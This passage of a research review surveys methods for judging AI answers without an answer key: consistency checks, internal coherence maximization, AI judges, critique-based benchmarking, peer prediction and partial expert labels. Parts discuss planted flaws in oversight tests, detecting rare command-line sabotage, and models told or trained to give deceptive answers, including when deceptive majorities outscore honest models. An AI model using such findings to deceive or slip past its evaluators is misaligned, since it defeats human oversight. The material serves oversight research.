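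This partly answers the objection. Planted flaws show how often an oversight method misses a failure that its users cannot see, which PGR on an ordinary benchmark does not measure. But someone has to think of a flaw before planting it, and the fusion generator is dangerous because nobody thought of the bomb. Also, if most of the planted triggers in a benchmark are simple patterns, a program that searches for simple patterns will score well but may find nothing in a model whose flaw arose naturally. The best protection is to vary everything about the test that isn't part of the analogy, such as the subject, the format and how the flaw works.

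### What a failed test can rule out

Even an imperfect analogy can show that a method is not good enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method has a 30% chance of working in the target setting. If it works there, it has a 90% chance of passing the laboratory test. If it doesn't, it still has a 60% chance of passing, because the laboratory is easier. Passing then raises the chance that the method works in the target setting from 30% to only 39%, while failing lowers it to 10%.

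Burns and colleagues take the low PGR of ordinary finetuning, especially on reward modelling, as evidence that today's training on human feedback will scale poorly to superhuman models. Their two disanalogies strengthen the argument because both would tend to make the laboratory results too optimistic. If ordinary finetuning recovers only 10% of the gap when the supervisor's mistakes are hard to copy and the model has probably seen similar material in pretraining, there is little reason to expect it to recover more when neither is true.

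A method's failure in the laboratory counts against it only if the laboratory is easier than the real problem, and in some respects it may not be. For example, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary finetuning with small students and far better with the largest. Researchers who had only small models in 2023 would have had good reason to abandon it.

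## Tests of consistency as a substitute for truth

Burns and colleagues hoped that researchers without an answer key could recognise good elicitation from properties such as the consistency of a model's answers. To check consistency, researchers need only questions whose answers constrain each other, such as whether a statement is true and whether its negation is true. They don't need to know which answer is right, so consistency is an obvious thing to measure in the target setting.

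### What a contradiction proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, illustrate consistency checks with a football forecast. A team must get through the group stage to win the World Cup, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning should give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group. If the second probability is lower than the first, at least one forecast is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. Both forecasts could still be wrong even if they are consistent.

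Suppose a student judges 500 statements and their negations, and contradicts itself on 100 of the pairs by answering "true" to both or "false" to both. Exactly one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, which makes 100 errors. In each of the other 400 pairs, the answers are either both right or both wrong. The student's accuracy is therefore between 10% and 90%. A student with no contradictions could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

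Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. Leela scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, so the score should stay the same. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions, applied several rotations and reflections to each, and recorded the largest change in the score. It was more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions and more than 0.5 for 0.09% (about 180). When two scores for the same position differ by 0.5, even an amateur who can't judge the position can tell that at least one score is wrong by 0.25 or more.

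The failure rate is much less informative about how good the engine is. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, so a stronger version of the same engine was more consistent. But Fluri and colleagues found that when engines differ in design, the stronger one is not necessarily more consistent. The rate also depends on how the test positions are chosen. A search that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did, for the strongest version they tested this way.

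### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Forecasting allows a direct test of consistency as a substitute for accuracy, because researchers can measure consistency immediately and accuracy once the events resolve. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues ran ten kinds of consistency check on a range of language models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). Their main measure of inconsistency is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For example, if a forecaster gives each of the two main US parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can bet against both and profit whoever wins.

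They compared this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Correlation, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions based on news articles |
|---|---|---|
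| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) lies within its logical limits | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Paleka and colleagues needed the outcomes to discover that the first check, which looks like an excellent substitute for accuracy, was the best of the ten. The combined measure predicted accuracy only a little better than the models' error rates on the MMLU exam questions did (0.55 and 0.38). A second way of measuring inconsistency did better, at 0.85 and 0.66. Part of the correlation exists because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

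The correlation is also of little use for improving a forecaster, since a forecaster can pass several checks by answering 50% to everything. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its probabilities until the guaranteed profit disappears. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation, serious violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious disagreements between paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

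Newer models pass some of these tests easily. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two simple checks that compare the probabilities a model gives to different outcomes of one event. A check that nearly every model passes can't separate good forecasters from bad ones. But contradictions are still common when a model answers each question separately. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster that combines GPT-5.1 with web search. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 1, but the sum was typically off by 0.22 (root mean square).

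Yuan and colleagues then compared several ways of repairing the forecasts:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "probabilities must add up to 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −41.5% |
| Language model trained to reconcile forecasts | −9.3% | −86.1% |

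The first two methods both remove every contradiction, but one improves accuracy and the other harms it. Averaging leaves more than half of the inconsistency and is still more accurate than both. The best method uses an answer key, since Yuan and colleagues trained it partly on the outcomes of past questions.

Moving to the nearest consistent probabilities has one advantage, which follows from the same geometry as the misfit theorem. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who thinks a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The nearest consistent forecasts are both 45%.

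| True probabilities | Total squared error before | Total squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 40% and 30% | 0.040 | 0.025 |

In the second case the forecaster's first number was exactly right, and the repair makes it worse. But the total squared error must fall in both cases, because the consistent probabilities form a convex set that contains the true ones. Moving to the nearest point in that set reduces the error by at least the squared distance moved, which is 0.005 here. Anyone can calculate this guaranteed gain before the election, but not which forecast will improve or how much error will remain. This may be why the forecaster that Paleka and colleagues built was not reliably more accurate, since it adjusts a group of related forecasts but returns only one of them.

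### Internal coherence maximization

Consistency can also supply labels for training. Methods that do this belong to unsupervised elicitation, which tries to bring out what a model knows without any external labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced one called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It searches for the set of labels with the highest score, where

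score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the pretrained model, after seeing the other questions with their labels, finds each remaining label easy to predict. This tends to happen when all the labels follow one concept the model already has, such as mathematical correctness. It also happens when every label is "true", and the second part of the score is there to rule this out. For example, two different answers to the same mathematics question can't both be true.

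The search works as follows:

1. Pick a few questions (usually eight), label them at random and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another question, preferably one with a logical connection to those already labelled. Labelled questions can come up again, which gives the search a chance to correct earlier mistakes.
3. Show the model the other labelled questions and take the label it considers most likely for this one.
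4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination of the two and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if it raises the score of the whole set. If it lowers the score, keep it only with some probability, which is smaller for larger drops and shrinks as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues then finetuned the model on the resulting labels, or put them in its prompt as examples, and compared the results with those from using correct or human labels in the same way.

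| Task | Accuracy with reference labels | Accuracy with ICM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a GSM8K problem correct? | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions) | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% (one person's labels) | 68.0% |

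The blog task comes closest to the target setting, since people reach only about 60% on it. If we treat people as the weak supervisor, ICM closed 19.7 of 20.5 points, a PGR of 0.96. But the bloggers had stated their own gender, and Wen and colleagues used those statements as an answer key to train the ceiling model and to score the people and both models. Every other result in the table also depends on an answer key. For Alpaca, the key is the majority vote of four people, so the 68.0% measures agreement with human opinion.

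Wen and colleagues also designed a task to be impossible for ICM. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. The model was not told about this preference, and ICM did no better than chance at choosing the better poem. A model could still label the poems coherently by their rhythm or imagery, so a high coherence score would not reveal the failure. Without an answer key, the poem labels might look as good as the blog labels.

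*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that fits both results. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole set, and shows that ICM maximises a closely related quantity. Searching for coherent answers therefore means searching for answers the model can describe in few bits. This works if the true answers are among them, which may be the case for arithmetic but is not for a private taste in poems.

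Their accuracy guarantee covers a method that balances coherence against fit to N correct labels. With probability 1 − δ, its accuracy is at least

1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), where G = 2 × (bits needed to describe the true answers) + 1.44

If the model needs 100 bits to describe the true answers, guaranteeing 80% accuracy with 95% confidence takes about 10,300 correct labels. The method may do much better in practice, but the guarantee doesn't hold without labels, a case for which Qiu and colleagues have only a conjecture. Nobody can calculate G without the true answers.

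### How much the coherence search contributes

Matching a model trained on correct labels is less impressive if cruder methods come close. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried several such methods on the same datasets in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. They first put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This alone recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between the untrained model with no examples and the same model with many correctly labelled ones. The examples probably show the model the format and subject of the task, and it can use that information even when the labels are wrong.

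Bootstrapping, which feeds the model's own predictions back to it as examples, recovered 83% to 100% of the gap when contradictions were removed after each round. A high recovery figure on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a method would elicit anything difficult.

The bottom of the gap is also uncertain. On the blog task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% for the untrained model, while Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect the prompt format explains part of the difference. Their ceiling was about 78%, which leaves a gap of only about three points.

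The ceiling depends on how many correct labels the model is finetuned on. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, finetuning on correct labels gained around 10 points. The unsupervised methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. The larger runs did not include ICM. If ICM stayed at 77% on GSM8K while the ceiling rose by 10 points, the share of the gap it closed, measured from the untrained model's 48%, would fall from 0.96 to 0.72. However, 30,000 labels may teach the model something new as well as elicit what it already knows, in which case the lower ceiling is the fairer one. A consistency score can't show which ceiling to use, because it contains no information about either.

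Shrivastava and colleagues also found that correct labels had leaked into the TruthfulQA result. The consistency rule for that dataset grouped the answers to each question by whether the answer key marked them true or false, and required the model to label every answer in a group alike. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg were grouped together as answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. If the model labels London false because the British government sits there, it will also label the other three false, even if it was uncertain about them.

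They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. Finding the peak requires the correct labels, as it does with early stopping in weak-to-strong training.

### Harder tests for unsupervised methods

Standard benchmarks may be unusually favorable to these methods. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets with three difficulties that real tasks are likely to have: some feature is more salient to the model than truth, nearly all the examples have the same label, or some questions have no definite answer.

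They tested methods that prompt a Llama model and methods that train a linear probe on its activations:

| Method | Labels used in training |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapped prompting | None |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS): find a direction in the activations that gives a claim and its denial confident, opposite scores | None |
| Principal component analysis (PCA): use the direction in which claims and their denials vary most | None |
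| Easy-to-hard probe | Correct labels for simple comparisons of numbers |
| Ceilings: prompt examples and a probe | Correct labels for the task itself |

Easy-to-hard training is the main alternative to training without labels. It assumes that people can label simple questions and that the model will apply the same notion of truth to difficult ones. The labels used for the ceilings contained information that a real user would lack. On the dataset with unanswerable questions, for example, they marked which claims were matters of opinion.

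**Features more salient than truth.** For each GSM8K problem, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. Canavan and colleagues added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. For most methods, changing a solution's punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense changed accuracy by less than 2. Features that were probably more salient to the model affected accuracy more.

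Labels can also track another feature instead of the requested one. Canavan and colleagues asked for factual correctness on LIAR, a collection of political statements with fact-checkers' verdicts. The labels from almost every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. They also asked which comments in an online set were sexually explicit, and the labels from all but one of the methods tracked toxicity at least about as closely as explicitness. Such labels can be perfectly consistent, since "left-wing" and "not left-wing" are opposites just as "true" and "false" are.

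Anyone looking for rare sabotage will have mostly harmless examples to train on. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware, and trained the methods on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. With 99% or 100% safe examples, the easy-to-hard probe reached 0.87 on the larger Llama model but only 0.67 on the smaller one, and no other method exceeded 0.75 on either.

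On GSM8K, CCS and PCA probes did worse when every training example was a correct solution, as expected, but surprisingly did as well as usual or better when every example was incorrect. Even the direction of the effect would have been hard to predict without an answer key.

**Unanswerable questions.** The last dataset mixes GSM8K solutions with political opinions. A good method should give the solutions very high or very low truth scores and the opinions intermediate ones. Canavan and colleagues measured this as the share of the total variation in scores that came from variation among the GSM8K solutions. The share is 50% if a method treats the two kinds of claim alike, and approaches 100% if it keeps all the opinions near the middle. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. A shorter account of the same work, *3 Challenges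 and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), adds that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

No method did well on all three challenges, and the scores may overstate some of the probes' performance. Unsupervised training can find a direction that separates true claims from false ones, but it doesn't determine which end is "true". For those probes, Canavan and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher AUROC, which requires knowing the correct answers. A probe that ranks claims the wrong way round 80% of the time therefore scores 0.8 instead of 0.2. They also took the activations from the layer where CCS had performed best on ordinary GSM8K.

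Choosing the direction requires only one bit of information, which is easy to get in a laboratory. If a probe classifies 80% of claims correctly when read in the right direction, 11 labelled examples are enough to choose that direction about 99% of the time. In the target setting, the examples would have to come from easier questions, where the right direction might be the opposite one.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combines the two approaches by training a probe on unlabelled hard questions and labelled easy ones together. The hard questions are meant to show which concepts matter in the task, and the easy ones to exclude concepts unrelated to truth. The other remedy is an ensemble that adds up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, in case some of them have found the right concept. One version reverses any probe that disagrees with the rest on more than half of the examples.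 Like accuracy estimates based on agreement, it can go wrong because the majority may share a mistake. Another version gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy questions.

Both remedies helped sometimes. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that avoided the political feature on LIAR, but they still confused explicit comments with toxic ones. Without the true labels, a researcher could not have told which dataset the ensembles had worked on.

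The experiments cover only models of 8 and 70 billion parameters that answered without writing out any reasoning, and they include neither finetuning nor weak-to-strong training. The mixture of arithmetic and politics is artificial, and some methods learned to tell the two apart. ICM with finetuning on a stronger model might do better, but its user would need labels to confirm this.

### Consistency scores and the terms of PGR

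A consistency test is more informative about the student's score than about the other two scores in PGR, because contradictions put an upper limit on the student's accuracy. The student with 100 contradictory pairs can't have an accuracy above 90%. If its supervisor's accuracy is known to be 60%, the numerator of PGR is at most 30 points. But if the supervisor's accuracy is also unknown, upper limits on both scores don't show how far apart they are.

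A method can remove all the inconsistency from a set of forecasts and still make them less accurate. Perfect consistency, unlike perfect elicitation, is known in advance, so one could take it as the ceiling and report the share of the inconsistency that a method removes. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the untrained language model would score 1.0 on this measure, even though it made the forecasts less accurate. The average of ten forecasts, which improved accuracy, would score about 0.4.

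Resolving contradictions also doesn't change accuracy by a fixed amount. The student's accuracy rises by 10 points if it resolves all 100 of its contradictory pairs correctly and falls by 10 points if it resolves them all incorrectly, but its consistency score is perfect in both cases.

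## Scoring with judges, critics, peers and partial expert labels

A model can be consistent and still wrong, so researchers without an answer key have also looked for ways to judge its answers from outside. Another AI model can mark each answer, or rival models can argue against it. A scoring rule can measure how well an answer predicts the answers of other models. Specialists who don't know the right answer can sometimes identify wrong ones. A method can replace the answer key in performance gap recovered (PGR) only if it produces accuracies, and several of these methods produce only a ranking.

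### AI judges and the models that resemble them

An AI judge is a language model that reads a question and an answer and decides from its own knowledge whether the answer is right. Its mistakes need not affect PGR. Suppose the judge passes a fraction p of right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. A model with true accuracy a then gets

judged accuracy = f + a(p − f)

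The added f and the factor (p − f) cancel in PGR, just as random errors in an answer key do. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both rates, p and f, in its estimate of accuracy. If the rates differ from model to model, these terms may not cancel.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the free-form answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions. The models also answered the same questions as multiple choice, which gave their true accuracies and showed how closely their choices matched each judge's. The measure of similarity was

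similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. Two models that each get 90% of yes/no questions right would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, although their multiple-choice accuracies were 41% and 51%, respectively. If the small model were the supervisor and the larger one the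 student, the judge's scores would show a loss of 4 points instead of the 10-point gain in multiple-choice accuracy.

Choosing a judge from another company may do little to make its errors independent. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. A panel of five strong judges may therefore provide far fewer than five independent opinions.

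### How many true labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that even an accurate judge can put models in exactly the wrong order. Suppose that the questions are yes/no and that every model is right wherever the judge is right. A model then agrees with the judge on all the questions the judge gets right, and on those where both are wrong:

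judged accuracy = judge's accuracy + (1 − a)

Better models get lower scores. With a judge that is 80% accurate, models that are 85%, 90% and 95% accurate score 95%, 90% and 85%. PGR is still 0.5, because its numerator and denominator both change sign.

Real models meet this condition only roughly. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the MMLU exam questions, to judge ten leading models, its ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed. In that case, PGR has no such protection.

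A judge that often agrees with human experts can still rank models incorrectly. If its verdicts are right 85% of the time, it can overrate one model by 15 percentage points and underrate another by 15, so without further assumptions its ranking is reliable only for models more than 30 points apart.

A small sample of true labels can remove the judge's bias. Suppose the judge passes 82% of a student's answers on a very large set of questions. On 200 questions with known answers, it passes 80% of the student's answers, but only 74% are correct. Subtracting this 6-point difference from 82% gives an estimate of 76%, which is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes.

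The number of true labels a judge saves depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the true ones. With unlimited judge verdicts and the best weighting of the two samples, n true labels give as precise an estimate as n / (1 − ρ²) would without the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that this effective number of labels can't exceed 2n if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges.

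For example, suppose a student and a judge each get 100 of 1,000 yes/no questions wrong. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 of the student's wrong answers but also marks 100 right answers as wrong, so half of the 200 answers it marks wrong are actually right. ρ² is then 4/9, so 100 true labels used with the judge are worth at most 180 true labels used alone.

In experiments on exam questions and chatbot conversations, Dorner and colleagues found that using a model as a judge rarely cut the number of true labels needed by more than half, and did so only when the best available models judged much weaker ones. In the target setting, the student is probably better than any available judge, and there may be no true labels for a judge to supplement.

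### Biases that comparisons cannot reveal

Judges often compare two answers instead of rating each one separately. Analysts usually fit a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons, which gives every answer a quality score and makes the judge's choice depend on the difference between the scores. Many judges favour long, elaborate answers, so an obvious correction is to add a term for length and estimate the bias along with the quality.

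Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the comparisons contain no information about how much of a judge's preference is bias. In their model, the log-odds that the judge prefers answer A to answer B are

(quality of A − quality of B) + c × (length of A − length of B) + k

where c is the judge's taste for length and k its preference for whichever answer comes first. Now add δ × length to the quality of every answer and subtract δ from c. Every probability stays the same. If a judge prefers a long answer to a short one 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1, the long answer may be better by 1, or the two may be equally good and the bias 1. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the choice of c made no difference to the fit, and 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. The "debiased" scores come from an assumption that quality and length are unrelated.

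This assumption is sometimes good enough. Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested 15 judges on sets of 30 answers assembled from true and false statements, with length assigned independently of truth. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the ranking found 50% of the five best answers without the correction and 82% with it. The correction made no difference for the strongest judges, which had little bias to remove, and it made the results worse on two other datasets. Their simulations suggest that the correction starts to do harm when the correlation between quality and length exceeds a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup.

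With trusted labels for ten or more answers, a researcher can check whether the correction helps for a particular judge and task. The researcher can instead measure c by presenting the same content at two lengths. Quality is the same in both versions, so any change in the verdicts must come from length. Similarly, showing the judge each pair in both orders measures its preference for the first answer.

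Rewriting answers can measure a judge's preference for a style, but not its preference for answers that share its misconceptions, because removing a misconception also changes the answer's quality.

### Answers that survive criticism

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes critique-resilient benchmarking, which counts an answer as correct unless a rival model identifies a specific error that a checker with limited time can confirm. No one has to judge whether the whole answer is right. A reviewer who can't verify a 50-page proof, for example, may still be able to check a claimed counterexample to one of its lemmas.

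1. One model, the benchmarker, writes a question and its own answer. All the other models look for errors in that answer and for flaws in the question. A single confirmed objection removes the question.
2. Another model answers the question. If it gives up, the benchmarker wins.
3. The benchmarker either accepts the answer, in which case the answerer wins, or points to a specific error or to a gap that makes the answer impossible to check.
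4. The two models can debate the objection for up to five turns each, and the remaining models vote on it. A unanimous vote is final. Otherwise a human decides, looking only at the disputed claim.

A second Bradley–Terry model turns the results into scores:

log-odds that the answer survives = answerer's strength − benchmarker's strength − extra difficulty of the question

The benchmarker's strength covers both writing hard questions and finding errors. The results can't distinguish these skills, since an answer may survive because the question was easy or because the critic missed a mistake.

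Marro and colleagues tried this on mathematics with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to leading systems of late 2025 such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Each model wrote a question in each of 44 areas, and 1,897 contests between an answer and a critic counted towards the scores. Scores fitted to part of the data predicted 92% of the remaining results, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common result.

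The ranking also had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.85 with rankings on three mathematics competitions. In the competitions, four of the models scored above 80% and the other four below 30%. Even a ranking that separated these two groups but was random within each would still have an average correlation of 0.76. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can tell strong models from weak ones, but poor evidence that it can tell two strong models apart.

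The result most relevant to the target setting is that the ranking of answerers hardly changed (correlations of 0.98 to 1) when each of the eight models replaced the humans as final adjudicator, even one as weak as GPT-3.5. But only 44 objections to answers had reached a human, so the replacement could affect few of the 1,897 results. False objections were also rare. The panels unanimously upheld 566 objections and rejected 10, so a checker that upheld every objection would have agreed with nearly all of those verdicts. Whether a weak checker can reject a clever but false objection is still largely untested.

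A confirmed error proves that an answer is wrong, but critics can miss errors in other answers. If checkers never confirm a false error, the share of answers with no confirmed error is an upper limit on accuracy.

Marro and colleagues estimated how many wrong answers go undetected by looking for contradictions between surviving answers to the same question. GPT-5.4 checked 3,779 pairs and found contradictions in 4.2%. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. They take this as a sign that fewer errors survive as models improve. It could also mean that strong models increasingly make the same errors, as Goel and colleagues found, since two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other.

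The method also needs subjects where wrong answers contain errors that someone can check locally, such as a failing test, a false step or an internal contradiction. Mathematics and programming often qualify. If a problem can be stated formally, a proof checker such as Lean can check the answer without critics, so the method is most useful for informal or partly specified problems. It helps little with judgements of taste, or with plans whose flaw is an omission.

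### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction comes from economics, where researchers wanted to reward people for honest reports that nobody could verify. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. One model, the source, is under evaluation. Another, the target, has answered the same question. A third model, called the expert although it can be very small, estimates how likely the target's answer is, before and after seeing the source's answer. The source's score is

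log P(target's answer, given source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

Each model serves in turn as source and as target. The idea is that an informative answer to a question helps the expert predict how other models will answer it.

Suppose several models answer a yes/no question, "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, and each model is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Before seeing the source's answer, the expert gives each possible answer from the target a probability of 0.5. Two models agree if both are right (probability 0.64) or both are wrong (0.04), so after seeing the source's answer, the expert gives a probability of 0.68 to the target agreeing with it. The source's score is log₂(0.68 / 0.5) = 0.44 if the target agrees and log₂(0.32 / 0.5) = −0.64 if it doesn't.

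| What the source does | Chance that the target agrees | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives its own answer | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Answers at random | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Gives the opposite of its own answer | 0.32 | −0.30 |

Under this scoring method, honesty earns the highest score even when nobody knows the right answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen prove this for models and experts that share the same expectations about how answers are related. No model can raise its score by lying if everyone else is honest, and no other equilibrium gives higher scores. They also prove an approximate version for large groups whose expectations differ.

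However, dishonest answers can score just as well. If every model in the example reversed its answers and the expert expected this, each would still average 0.10. Honesty also means only that a model reports what it believes, so models that share a misconception and report it faithfully score well too.

A model's score depends on the other models in its group. An honest model that is right 80% of the time averages 0.10 when the other models are equally accurate, but only 0.01 when they are right 60% of the time. Scores from one group can rank its members, but they don't measure how often any of them is right.

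In tests on about 37,000 questions from 85 subject areas, larger Llama models generally scored higher than smaller ones. Across subject areas, the average score had a correlation of 0.50 with accuracy. The correlation was about 0.8 for mathematics, near zero for the humanities, and negative for general knowledge.

Peer prediction also worked as a training signal. Qiu, Carroll and Allen trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using an expert with 135 million parameters, and it regained most of the lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of a judge 50 times the expert's size worked less well.

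The most surprising result is that the scores separated honest models from deceptive ones more clearly as the models became larger relative to the expert evaluating them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen tested this by telling some copies of one model to answer honestly and others to give convincing falsehoods. The pattern held even when the models were over 100 times the expert's size. The likely reason is that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself and has to rely on the model, so a deceptive model harms its predictions more and gets a lower score. AI judges, by contrast, did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size.

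But a wider gap doesn't always help. In another test, with 36 pairings of expert and evaluated model, the honest copy scored higher than the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of the questions. The best result came from an expert larger than the models it evaluated.

The choice of expert matters even more when the aim is to recognise correct answers, not just honest ones. The table shows the correlation between scores and correctness for models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Such correlations tend to be low when one of the two variables can only be right or wrong.

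| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu, Carroll and Allen suggest choosing the expert on a small set of tasks with known answers. This assumes the best expert for those tasks is also best for harder ones.

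The scoring can also favour deceptive models when there are enough of them. In groups of four, a 7-billion-parameter expert gave higher scores to the deceptive models once they made up half the group. A 360-million-parameter expert still gave the honest ones higher scores when the group was evenly split, but its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

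Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but quite sure the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such statements, called complementary labels, to estimate a model's accuracy.

Suppose each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, the researcher picks one of these specialists at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in their field. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one wrong option. Because the researcher picks the specialist at random, every wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out.

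Now count how often the model avoids the ruled-out option. If the model is right, it always does. If it is wrong, its answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, and it avoids the ruled-out one with probability (K − 2) / (K − 1). With accuracy A, the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out option is

q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2) / (K − 1)

Solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If a model avoids the ruled-out option on 90% of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, even if nobody knows the answer to any of the questions counted.

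The price is a larger sampling error. To match the precision of one full label takes

1 + (K − 2) / A

complementary labels. That is about 3.9 with four options and an accuracy of 70%, but 71 with sixteen options and an accuracy of 20%. For a supervisor at 60% and a student at 75%, with 1,000 four-option questions each, the 15-point gain has a standard error of about 4.2 points, compared with 2.1 points with full labels.

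The estimate relies on specialists being chosen at random. Suppose a model is right on 70% of four-option questions, and the specialists always rule out an option so implausible that the model never picks it. Then q is 1 and the estimate is 100%. If they instead rule out the model's answer whenever it is wrong, q is 0.7 and the estimate is 10%. Researchers who sent each case to the most relevant specialist, as a hospital would, could therefore overestimate or underestimate the model's accuracy.

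The specialists must also be right about their own fields, because the formula multiplies their mistakes. If 2% of the "no" answers wrongly rule out the correct option, regardless of the model's answer, the estimate in this example falls from 70% to about 66%. The error could be larger when a model is right for reasons the specialist doesn't understand.

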